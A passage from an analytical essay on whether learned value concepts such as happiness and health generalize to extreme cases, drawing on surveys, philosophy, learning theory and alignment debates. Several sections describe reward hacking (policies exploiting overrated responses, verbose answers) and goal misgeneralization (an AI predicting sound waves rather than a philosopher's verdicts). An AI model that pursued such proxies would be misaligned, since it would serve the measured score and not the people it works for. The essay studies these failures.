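| Paraguay | 6.20 | 57 | 92% |
| Indonesia | 5.62 | 87 | 91% |

Aaj TV's *World's happiest country?* reports that Indonesia also came first among 29 countries when the polling company Ipsos asked people in 2026 how happy they were. About 85% of Indonesians said they were happy, although the country ranks 87th on the ladder.

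Alexander contrasts a Finn who is satisfied with life but feels little positive emotion with a Costa Rican who is the reverse. The example no longer fits the data well, because Costa Rica ranks fourth on the life-satisfaction ladder, a third of a point behind Finland. A country can also rank near the top on both measures, as Denmark does.

*Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* compares 132 nations and finds that people's sense of meaning, unlike their ladder scores, is higher in poor nations, partly because people there are more religious. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. They combined ten questions about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships into one index, on which Indonesia came first and Sweden 18th. When they added two questions about money worries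 and kept the same answers to the first ten, Sweden rose to 13th and India fell from 12th to 19th.

Even a single question leaves open what to count. Martela explains in *Is Finland really the happiest country?* that Finland leads because it has so few extremely unhappy people, not because it has more extremely happy people than other countries.

These results show that several measurable things called "happiness" can diverge, but they do not establish Alexander's next claim, that people mean different things by the word.

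### Two learners and a transit map

Alexander imagines a child whose parents tell her that a millionaire is happy and a prisoner is sad. After enough examples she can use the word "happy", but she can't tell from them whether it refers to satisfaction with life or to positive emotion, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner has neither. How much weight she gives each depends on some accident of her starting point.

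In Alexander's illustration, two people learn the word this way. One rates Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the other rates Costa Rica at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both immediately say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. Drawing the line that best fits all the examples would correctly settle their dispute only if both quantities are measurable and matter equally, and Alexander sees no way to establish either.

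He then says the essay is really about morality. Most moral theories imply that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, and the theories seem plausible largely because they fit such cases. But taken to the limit, they lead to very different outcomes. Maximizing total well-being, as utilitarianism requires, would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while following a religious morality would mean everyone singing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

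Alexander then abandons the statistical picture of correlated measures that diverge at their extremes, because it understates how far values diverge. The person with the strongest arm still has a good grip, but a believer would consider a universe of drugged rats an abomination, not second best. Alexander prefers a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger on that stretch doesn't need to know which line she is on. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

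The map describes a conflict within one person as well as between people. Alexander says he feels morally drawn to follow all the lines at once. He can't do this past the fork, and each destination repels him because it is so far from the others. If he is typical, an AI could not find the human answer just by questioning one person patiently.

But revulsion is also a judgment, so an extreme case can have a clear answer, particularly when the answer is no. Someone who cannot say which distant future is best may be quite sure that the rats and the stone cubes are both bad. Most people would also reject the sedation clinic without hesitation, even though it is far from anything in ordinary medicine.

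### Whether meaning and pleasure conflict in ordinary life

In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Guzey disputes the assumption that the ingredients of happiness go together. He argues that the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal, so every gain in meaning brings an equal loss of positive emotion. He cites a chief executive who finds the job almost unbearable but also energizing, and veterans who both hated and loved war.

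Surveys contradict him. In *Financial Resources Impact the Relationship between Meaning and Happiness*, Catapano, Quoidbach and colleagues (2022) analyzed three datasets covering more than 500,000 people and found that happiness correlated positively with meaning in every income group. They measured happiness mainly by whether people had smiled, enjoyed themselves and felt happy the day before.

| Sample | People | Lowest third | Middle | Highest third |
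|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by income | 349,585 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 123 countries, by income | 174,049 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| France, by self-rated social position | 27,948 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The American groups are income brackets, not exact thirds. The worldwide figures are low partly because the survey asked about meaning with a single yes-or-no question. Catapano and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the daily events people found meaningful tended to make them happy too.

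Guzey is more convincing when he points out that nobody can survey every possible way to live. He adds cases to his chart until no pattern is left, and concludes that a writer can always pick the cases that suit the argument. A correlation between meaning and pleasure among people alive today might not hold in lives that an AI could make possible.

The correlation between life satisfaction and meaning can also change sign depending on whether one compares individuals or nations. The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi, quoted in Psychologie Aktuell's *Residents of poorer nations find greater meaning in life*, says that Americans who are satisfied with their lives also tend to find them meaningful. But when he and Ed Diener compared nations, they found that the conditions associated with more satisfaction were associated with less meaning.

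Something similar happens under optimization. Care homes with more staff can offer both more infection control and more company, so homes with more of one would also have more of the other. But in a home where all staff hours are already in use, more time on one means less for the other. A thorough optimizer ends up with no spare hours, so Guzey's trade-off may exist for the best available lives even though it doesn't for ordinary ones.

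The surveys cause a different problem for Alexander's suggestion that two people might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, they put a random pair of people in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. With the correlation of 0.38 from the middle American group, someone who judged happiness only by feelings and someone who judged it only by meaning would agree on 62% of pairs. If each used both measures, one weighting them 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80, their scores would have a correlation of 0.72 and they would agree on 76%. Agreement on 99.9% requires a correlation of 0.999995.

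Noise in survey answers lowers correlations, so real agreement is probably higher than 76%. Still, it seems likely that people agree so easily about happiness because they mostly compare very different lives, such as the millionaire's and the prisoner's. If so, their concepts could diverge even in cases that are far from extreme.

### How many versions of a word people hold

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the different meanings people attach to common words. They recruited 1,799 Americans and assigned each one an animal or a politician. A person assigned "finch" might be asked whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person compared 36 pairs twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would choose the same answer.

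People gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. A statistical model sorted them into groups with similar patterns of answers, adding a group only when the better fit justified the extra complexity. With about 100 people per word, it found between 5 and 13 versions of the concept for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people held the same version was between 14% and 70% for animals, and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

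In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. Under the model, each word again had several versions, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

People were largely unaware of these differences. Except when agreement was very high, they expected about two thirds of others to choose as they did, regardless of how many actually did. Most thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody agreed with them. This supports Alexander's suspicion that two people could have different concepts without finding out.

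Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. The 33% can't be a simple rate of matching answers, because random pairs of people answering a question with two options must match about half the time or more. An even split gives 50%, and any other split gives a higher figure. The groups are therefore better evidence of variation.

The experiments behind these groups measured how people relate a word to other words, not where they apply it. Two birdwatchers may disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree about every bird in the garden. The experiments also didn't test value words. But Marti and colleagues expect questions about borderline cases to reveal more variety, and they cite William Labov's finding that people disagree more about odd cups and bowls than about typical ones. If people mean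 different things by a word, a model that learns only one meaning will match some people better than others. Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* adapts the same task to study how training narrows the range of concepts that models express.

### Whether happiness includes a moral judgment

Psychologists usually define happiness by what a person feels and how satisfied she is, but ordinary people may define it differently. *True happiness* (2017) reports five studies in which judgments about the morality of someone's life affected judgments of how happy that person was. Both academic researchers and untrained participants showed the effect.

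The later studies in *True happiness* test other explanations for the effect. Neither a general bias in people's motives, nor a belief that the world is just, nor an assumption that immoral people feel worse accounted for it. In the fifth study, moral value but not other kinds of value appeared to be part of the criteria for happiness. *The Good in Happiness* (2014) proposes that being happy means having positive psychological states that are good to have, which would fit much of this evidence.

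The evidence is mixed. In other experiments, characters wronged outsiders with their own society's approval. Most participants denied that these characters had a good life but considered them no less happy. The philosopher Dan Haybron tested the case of a man who believes his life is going well when it is a catastrophe. Participants said the man was happy but lacked well-being, according to The Brains Blog's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009).

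Happiness and well-being usually go together, so a request to make people happy sounds much like a request to improve their well-being. The requests differ for an AI that could keep everyone pleasantly deluded. Such an AI could match the ordinary concept of happiness exactly and still produce something the requester did not want, because the requester had used "happiness" as a proxy for a good life.

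### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, believing all of it was real. He thought people would refuse to plug in for life, which would show that they care about more than how their lives feel. When Dan Weijers put a version of the question to students, 84% refused.

But plugging in also means leaving the life you have. People often prefer what they have just because they have it, which psychologists call status quo bias. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested for this by asking students to imagine learning that they had always lived in such a machine and could now leave it. If people simply wanted contact with reality, most should have chosen to leave.

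| What he told students about their real life | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are millionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

Half the students would keep the simulated life they knew rather than leave it for a real life as a rich artist. The prison result shows that they also cared about how pleasant the alternative was.

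Weijers tried to remove the status quo. In his version, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, and must choose one permanently. When asked what would be best for the stranger, 55% of participants chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of participants would accept a machine, but 53% would accept a pill with similar effects.

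Refusals of Nozick's experience machine fall from 84% to 45% when the question concerns a stranger with no settled life to lose. Nearly half still chose reality for a man whose real life had been much the worse, so the drop doesn't show that people are indifferent to reality. But an AI that learned from answers to Nozick's original question would have no way to measure how much of the refusal comes from valuing reality and how much from a dislike of tanks or of change.

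Experts also disagree. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues say in a joint paper that Leiter accepts Nozick's argument, two others reject it, and a fourth is ambivalent because of experiments like these.

### Two definitions of health

Although doctors can measure much of health, Boorse's definition of it and the World Health Organization's differ on whether enhancement improves it. Under both definitions, pneumonia is bad for health and curing it is good.

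Suppose a healthy woman of 30 takes a treatment that lets her remember everything she reads and feel rested after three hours of sleep. On Boorse's view she is no healthier than before, because none of her functions was below the typical level. On the WHO's view, the treatment makes her healthier if it improves her physical, mental or social well-being, but it could also make her less healthy, for instance if she grows bored with her friends and loses them.

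An AI that pursued health as Boorse defines it would have nothing left to do for people once they were free of disease, while one that pursued health as the WHO defines it would never finish. VanderWeele and colleagues, who use the WHO's definition as one way to divide up well-being, note that nobody flourishes perfectly and there is always room for improvement. They also discuss proposals to add spiritual well-being as another component, and acknowledge that the world's religions would struggle to agree on what it is. Applying the WHO's broader definition therefore still requires deciding what counts as well-being.

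Boorse's definition looks more exact, but enhancement can make its answers unclear too. If nearly everyone took the treatment, perfect memory would become typical. Someone whose memory is normal by today's standards would then count as diseased, provided that "typical" refers to the people alive at the time. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to choose a comparison group, and that choice rarely matters as much in present-day medicine.

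### What could settle a new case

People's concepts may not yet have answers in extreme cases. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann observed that our concepts have an "open texture". We define them against the possibilities we have thought of, and new ones can always turn up. If a creature looked like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, we would have no rule for whether to call it a cat. This differs from ordinary vagueness because, although we can make "tall" precise by naming a height, we can't write rules in advance for possibilities we haven't thought of.

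If "happiness" is like this, its meaning doesn't settle whether it applies to lifelong simulation, so an AI that extends the word to that case makes no mistake about meaning. But it has no authority to make that decision, which belongs to the people affected. Courts make small decisions of this kind. Marti and colleagues mention the US Supreme Court's 1893 ruling that a tomato is a vegetable for tax purposes. People can accept such a ruling because they know who made it and can change the law, but they may never notice that an AI has made a similar decision.

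A second view is that the human answer is whatever people would conclude if they knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at something like this, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. On this view, an AI diverges when its answer differs from what people would conclude after that reflection, and people's present opinions can diverge in the same way. The experience-machine studies make this view attractive, because someone who noticed her own status quo bias could correct for it.

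Reflection may not lead everyone to the same answer, though. Two people who weight the ingredients of happiness differently could each become more consistent and end up disagreeing more. A reader of *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* on the forum LessWrong argued that Alexander must have some underlying moral system, or else the extreme outcomes would leave him indifferent. Another replied that his disgust at them may be only an instinctive first reaction, which careful thought might discard without replacing it with anything definite. The second reader seems right that disgust can't prove a complete system exists, but it is still some evidence about what reflection would reject.

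The third view is that there are moral facts that are true whatever anyone thinks. An AI that disagreed with all of humanity about the experience machine could then be correct, and its disagreement would at most be a sign of error. Alexander says his problem troubles only people who, like him, think that morality depends on our conceptions. He says those who believe in moral facts should "just do the thing that's actually ethical".

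If there are moral facts about extreme cases, people still have to find out what they are. Much of their evidence consists of judgments about familiar cases, where the competing theories agree, so those judgments don't show which theory is right about the extremes. An AI that learns from them has the same problem. Moral facts also would not settle the meaning of every word. Even if people ought to enter an experience machine, it would not follow that someone who asked for "health" had asked for that.

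Another LessWrong reader suggested a way to act without choosing among the views. The AI would score each option under every plausible reading of a value, adjust the scores so that the readings roughly agree on ordinary cases, and pick the option whose lowest score is highest. With the two graders of health, the sedated life's lowest score is 400 points and the runner's is 855, so the AI would choose the runner's. This rule would also reject a wonderful new option if a single reading gave it a low score, and it doesn't protect against an option that every reading scores too high.

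## Whether training examples can settle distant cases

An AI that learned from ordinary cases may disagree with people about a strange new case, even when people have a clear answer, because several rules can fit the same examples. Suppose a learner measures some quantity only for inputs between 0 and 1. Both f(x) = x and g(x) = x − 0.01x³ might describe it.

| x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.499 |
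| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | −60 |

The rules differ by at most 0.01 between 0 and 1, so we can't tell them apart there using measurements with a larger error, but at 20 they differ by 80.

If the errors are random, averaging many measurements reduces them. With a typical error of 0.1, the average of 400 measurements at x = 1 has a typical error of 0.005, half the difference between the rules. Averaging doesn't remove an error that every measurement shares, such as something all human raters overlook. It also can't reveal a change of regime, as when a third rule equals x exactly up to 1 and turns downward afterward.

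### Grue and quus

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show that this problem affects all reasoning from examples. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

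Nobody expects blue emeralds, but it is hard to say why the evidence favors green ones. "Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman answered that this depends on which words you start with. Let "bleen" mean the reverse of "grue": blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. To someone who grew up with these two words, "green" is the contrived one, since it means grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise. Goodman proposed that people rely on words that have served them well in past predictions. That may be true of people, but a machine with a different history could rely on different ones.

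Saul Kripke's 1982 version is about what a person means. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A skeptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both operations, and the skeptic denies that any other fact about her, even one about her mind, settles which she meant.

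An AI that learns a value word is closer to Kripke's case than to Goodman's. We could settle Goodman's question by looking at emeralds after 2100, but no physical discovery about the sedation clinic would tell us whether "healthy" covers it. The two graders of health resemble plus and quus because both fit the six ordinary patients, though they are less contrived. With addition, we can usually ask the woman what 68 + 57 is and accept her answer, because she answers confidently and other people agree with her.

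### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 is a similar result about averages. Suppose three yes-or-no questions describe a patient, which gives eight kinds of patient, and a learner has the correct label, healthy or unhealthy, for six of them. The other two can be labeled in four ways. If all four are equally likely, any guess about those two kinds will be right half the time on average, so copying the label of the most similar known patient works no better than copying that of the least similar.

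Much more data would not settle the unlabeled cases. Twenty yes-or-no questions distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of patient. Someone who labels a million of them has covered 95%, but under the same assumption still knows nothing about the rest.

The theorem assumes that every combination of labels has the same prior probability, meaning its probability before the learner sees the examples. If that were true of health, health would follow no pattern, and doctors could not learn from experience either. Doctors do learn, so the assumption doesn't describe the world they work in.

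A better prior would change which rule a learner favors when the examples fit more than one. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two rules after the examples equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two rules give the examples. If both rules predict the examples equally well, that ratio is 1, so a learner that starts with odds of a thousand to one in favor of f over g ends with the same odds, however many such examples it sees. The examples eliminate some rules, and the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever apart from the examples makes it prefer one way of generalizing to another, determines which of the remaining rules it favors.

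Maier and colleagues point out that vastly more predictors fit a finite sample than are correct. This alone doesn't make a wrong predictor likely, because a strong enough inductive bias can lead a model to the right one, however many others fit. They accept that a model generalizes correctly when its inductive bias matches the structure of the world, but they worry that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, which can be shortcuts. For instance, a model that learned to recognize insects from nature photographs may associate leaves with insects and fail when an insect appears on an unusual background.

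### A bound on error in a new domain

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible world. In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a result about a single move from one domain to another. For any classifier the learner could choose,

error in the new domain ≤ error in the training domain + D + λ.

Any two classifiers the learner could have chosen disagree at some rate in each domain. D is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. λ is the lowest combined error on the two domains that any single available classifier achieves.

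Suppose the learner can choose only the disease grader or the ability grader, and each classes a patient as healthy if it gives her a score of at least 5. Suppose also that the ability grader is correct and that the two disagree about 1% of ordinary patients. If half the population lived in the sedation clinic in the future, the graders would disagree about everyone in the clinic and 1% of everyone else, or 50.5% of people overall.

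| Term | Value for the disease grader |
|---|---|
| Error among ordinary patients | 1% |
| D | 49.5% |
| λ | 0% |
| Bound on error in the new population | 50.5% |

The disease grader's actual error in the new population is also 50.5%, so in this example the bound is exact.

More data about ordinary patients can reduce only the first term. Developers can estimate D without labels, but they need cases from the new domain. To estimate λ, they also need correct labels for those cases. Here λ is zero only because the example assumes that the ability grader is right about the clinic. If people have no settled answer about some future case, the error on that case is undefined.

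Optimization makes D much larger. The new domain can consist of only the option an optimizer selects. If the learner could have chosen either of two classifiers that almost always agree on ordinary cases but disagree about that option, D is close to 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. A large neural network can represent so many classifiers that such a pair almost certainly exists. This doesn't prove that the learner will fail, because the classifier that training produces may be right about the selected option.

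### Accurate rewards and bad policies

The same difficulty is worse for reward models, because the training that uses their scores also determines which cases they score next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains how a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still produce a policy (a rule for choosing responses) with large regret, meaning that the policy's true reward falls far short of the best achievable. Training favors responses that the reward model overrates, as in Yudkowsky's auction.

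Suppose a model can give a million different responses, all of which appeared equally often when people compared them, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward model scores every response correctly except one, which it scores at 1.01 although its true reward is 0. The reward model's average error is only about a millionth of a point, but a policy that always gives the top-scoring response will always give that one and earn a true reward of 0.

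A small average error can be good enough for a quantilizer, which makes no response more than k times as likely as it was under the old policy. The reward model's average error under the new policy is then at most k times the old average. The model might overrate the policy it favors by that much and underrate the best policy within the limit by the same amount, so the regret, meaning the loss compared with that best policy, is at most 2k times the old average error. If the old average error is about 0.000001 points, the regret is at most about 0.002 points when k is 1,000. When k is a million, the bound rises to about 2 points, which is too loose to be useful.

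*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the policy it leads to rather than by its prediction error on the original data. It proves limits on regret for rewards that depend on a single combination of features, a condition that human values are unlikely to meet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a familiar failure in chatbots, where a reward model gives higher scores to long answers and the policy learns to write needlessly long ones. The preference data contain little information about such answers because few of them existed when people made the comparisons.

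### Why behavior does not reveal preferences

Instead of asking for ratings, an AI could infer what people want from what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior doesn't settle what a person wants, even if the AI can predict what that person would do in every situation.

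One model divides a person into a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns that function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A woman who smokes every day might have a reward function that scores smoking highly, or one that scores it poorly and a planner whose biases lead her to smoke anyway.

| What she wants | How she plans | Should an AI help her quit? |
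|---|---|---|
| To do whatever she does, including smoking | She chooses what she wants most | No |
| To be healthy | She gives in to cravings | Yes |
| Nothing | She would act the same whatever she wanted | It makes no difference |
| The opposite of whatever she does | She chooses what she wants least | Yes, and reverse the rest of her life too |

Every row predicts her behavior perfectly. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the same behavior, since the planner can ignore the reward and simply output what she does.

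A preference for simple explanations won't rule out the three absurd rows, even though only the row about cravings sounds like a real person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits her behavior contains enough information to generate that behavior, so none can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The three absurd explanations need little more than the behavior and a few lines of code, so they are among the simplest possible.

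The sensible row is probably more complicated, because it has to describe her biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for chocolate or wine after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann present this added complexity as a conjecture. They also show, without relying on it, that reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation that fits equally well and is about as simple. An AI therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

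They do assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. As Goodman argued with "grue", what counts as simple depends on the language.

An AI that knows nothing about the reward can't protect people by hedging. Suppose it must press one of two buttons, one worth +1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. The wrong button scores 2 points less than the right one, a shortfall called regret. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 1 point, and no strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that in any environment, the worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

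Asking the woman whether she wants to quit isn't enough by itself, because her answer is also behavior, and it shows what she wants only if people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption and argue that an AI can't derive it from observation alone. But they hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data.

That hope seems reasonable. People constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. Language models learn from text full of such judgments. Treating the judgments as mostly right is itself a normative assumption, but developers can choose to make it.

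### How people learn from so few examples

Children learn to talk, so examples must settle more than these theorems suggest. Part of the explanation, proposed by Goodman, is the overhypothesis, a belief about how whole categories behave. If every bag of marbles you have opened contained marbles of a single color, you can infer from one red marble in a new bag that the others are red too. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) gives the example of children who conclude that dogs in general bark, because they expect animals of one kind to make the same sound.

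It is uncertain whether AI systems form the same overhypotheses. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, Cacioli (2026) trained small language models on artificial text in which objects of the same category always had the same shape, then tested them on invented words. A child who has noticed that shape defines categories can apply this to a new word almost at once. Across 120 training runs, the models retrieved examples they had learned but did not form the general rule. The largest model had only 25.6 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the result may be weak evidence about current systems.

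*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026), a study of verbs, supports the opposite view. Children sometimes say things like "you can't happy me", which suggests that they learn general patterns early and apply them too widely, instead of memorizing phrases first. The paper tests which order language models follow and concludes that abstraction drives their learning too. Neither experiment involves value words, and a model that learns grammar as a child does might not learn what counts as a good life in the same way.

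### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more general reason to expect AI systems to share our concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the world makes certain summaries useful to almost any mind, so very different minds will come to use roughly the same ones. For example, a gas has far too many molecules to track, but its temperature captures nearly all the information that one part of the gas carries about a distant part.

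*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) lists some evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the candidate meanings in mind. Researchers find structures inside neural networks that seem to match human concepts, and they can often merge separately trained networks into one that works.

The paper then asks when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be a function of another's. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, but they may explain the connection between those parts with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

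- *Mediation:* once you know the variable, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy:* you can work out the variable from either part alone.

In a gas whose temperature has evened out, the temperature approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it from a small sample taken anywhere in the gas, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one corner gives you no further information about those in another.

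If a person's concept is natural, it is something the two parts have in common. Any variable the AI uses to explain the connection between the parts must determine everything they have in common, including the person's concept. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no other kind of concept has this guarantee, because the AI could always use one of the two parts as its hidden variable. The person's concept would then be recoverable only if that part alone revealed it.

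The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. A second batch of 1,000 flips nearly always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

Happiness meets these conditions much less well than temperature does. Redundancy would mean that you could work out how happy someone is from any one aspect of her life. But in the American survey data, feelings and a sense of meaning had a correlation of only about 0.4, so knowing one leaves a lot of doubt about the other, even allowing for noisy answers.

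The guarantee also covers only situations in which both agents make the same predictions and the conditions hold. If you heat one side of the gas, samples from different places give different temperatures, and no single number summarizes the whole. An optimizer could similarly separate the signs of happiness. A person's smile, words and brain activity usually go together, but they may not if she has an electrode in her pleasure center. A concept that people and an AI share in ordinary life could therefore split into several in the extreme cases this report covers.

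### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 LessWrong post, Wentworth guesses that disagreement over this hypothesis explains most of the difference between his views and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had written that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If so, Wentworth argues, people could not reliably express any goal in the terms the AI uses. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would go by its own concept of "human" and might replace us with something that fits that concept but takes fewer resources. Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable if Yudkowsky were right on this point, but he gives that about a 10–20% chance.

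Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was milder than the passage Wentworth had quoted. He expects some overlap in concepts used to predict nature, such as electrons, less in concepts about what one can do, and least in "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it. He considers human values heavily reflective.

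People care about their own feelings and about controlling their own futures, so their values depend on what human minds are like. But an AI can learn facts about minds unlike its own. One commenter expects any system that predicts people well to represent their values, because people act on those values. Wentworth returned to the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* a year and a half later and said that "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for any mind that models humans. He still expects an AI to use the concept very differently from how people do.

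Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree less than the post suggests. Yudkowsky suspected that they disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at a goal its builders choose, even if the AI has a suitable concept for that goal. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect machine learning to do that either.

Other commenters argued about the evidence from inside neural networks. One cited the many recognizable concepts researchers had found in Claude and GPT-4. The GPT-4 paper's first author replied that such findings are easy to overrate. In the older model GPT-2, his team had found a neuron that seemed to respond to the word "stop" but actually responded to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". The examples that activated it fit the label, so the team saw the mistake only when they checked other uses of "stop", most of which didn't activate it.

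### Predicting a verdict and pursuing it

The longest exchange under the post concerns an imaginary AI that models the world as quantum fields. It can predict people perfectly by simulating them, but it doesn't use concepts such as people, companies or happiness. One commenter saw no difficulty in asking this AI to improve a company in a way people would accept after long deliberation, because it could predict what they would call "the company" and what they would accept. Wentworth replied that the AI's goal would still be defined in its own concepts, which might differ greatly from ours in unfamiliar cases.

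Another commenter explained how that could happen. If training rewards an AI for predicting a philosopher's moral verdicts, the AI might learn to model the philosopher, or it might learn to predict the sound waves in the part of the room where she sits. Both methods work equally well while she is there. Once she leaves, an AI that learned the second method keeps predicting sound waves in an empty room, and what it maximizes then has nothing to do with ethics.

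His opponent answered that developers always test a model on examples they kept out of training, and that a company would soon notice and fix a model that failed on new data. But those test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the philosopher is in the room for all of them. A test can reveal the problem only if it changes the relevant condition. Developers also can't test a model's prediction of what she would have said about a plan nobody showed her, because they have no verdict from her to compare it with.

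The example of a mind that thinks only in quantum fields is deliberately far-fetched, and language models already learn human concepts from text. The exchange is more relevant to today's systems when a commenter distinguishes understanding what people want from acting on it, as Soares does. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to predict how people would rate an outcome, but only particular training would make it pursue outcomes they would rate highly.

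Every rating a model receives in training may fit both "what people would endorse" and "what this rater will score highly", so the ratings alone don't determine which of the two becomes the model's goal.

### What more data can do

One well-chosen example can be as informative as hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose a learner knows that health is a weighted average of freedom from disease and ability to act, but not whether the disease grader or the ability grader has the right weights. The graders differ by at most 0.3 points on the six ordinary patients, but by 6 points on the sedation clinic. The number of noisy ratings needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so a single rating of the clinic is as informative as at least 400 ratings of an ordinary patient.

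But someone has to think of the clinic first, and the calculation assumes that only those two quantities matter. The learner could not infer from a rating of the clinic whether perfect memory makes a woman healthier.

People cannot rate every possible case. Thirty yes-or-no features define more than a billion kinds of case, and a person who judged one every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 340 years to judge them all.

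Developers can instead use the optimizer to find which cases need attention. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. However, the method can only reweight existing examples, and the original dataset may not contain a response that used to be very rare but that the new policy produces constantly.

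Collecting new ratings of the policy's current responses fills that gap, provided people can judge those responses. But people may not be able to follow a complicated plan, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their own values can shift for reasons as trivial as the order of the questions.

Even a correct example can have too little influence if it is rare. Suppose the intended goal and a proxy recommend different actions in one training situation out of 1,000, and following the proxy there lowers the score by 1 point. The average score falls by only 0.001 points. A training process that stops once it is within 0.01 points of the best average score may never correct the mistake.

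*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training to maximize expected value permits this kind of failure. Training to minimize the largest expected regret must avoid it, if the training gets close enough to the optimum, because a single bad situation then counts in full. Developers who have thought of a revealing case can therefore give it much more weight, but the training process must still be able to construct that case and score it correctly.

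### What is left to experiment

The theorems show that no method can settle distant cases from examples without a bias toward some answers over others. They also show that no method can infer what people want from their behavior without an assumption about how wants lead to actions. More computing power will not change either result.

A network trained on human text won't necessarily generalize in a way people would reject. That depends on its inductive bias, which nobody can yet work out from the network's design. Researchers have to measure it, either by giving people and models the same unfamiliar cases and comparing their answers, or by searching for the options a model rates highest and asking people to judge them.

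## Experiments that search for what a model rates highest

The most direct way to find where a learned standard fails is to search for what it rates highest and examine the results. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2020 by training language models to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. A little of this training produced summaries that people preferred, but much more of it produced worse summaries that the reward model still rated higher.

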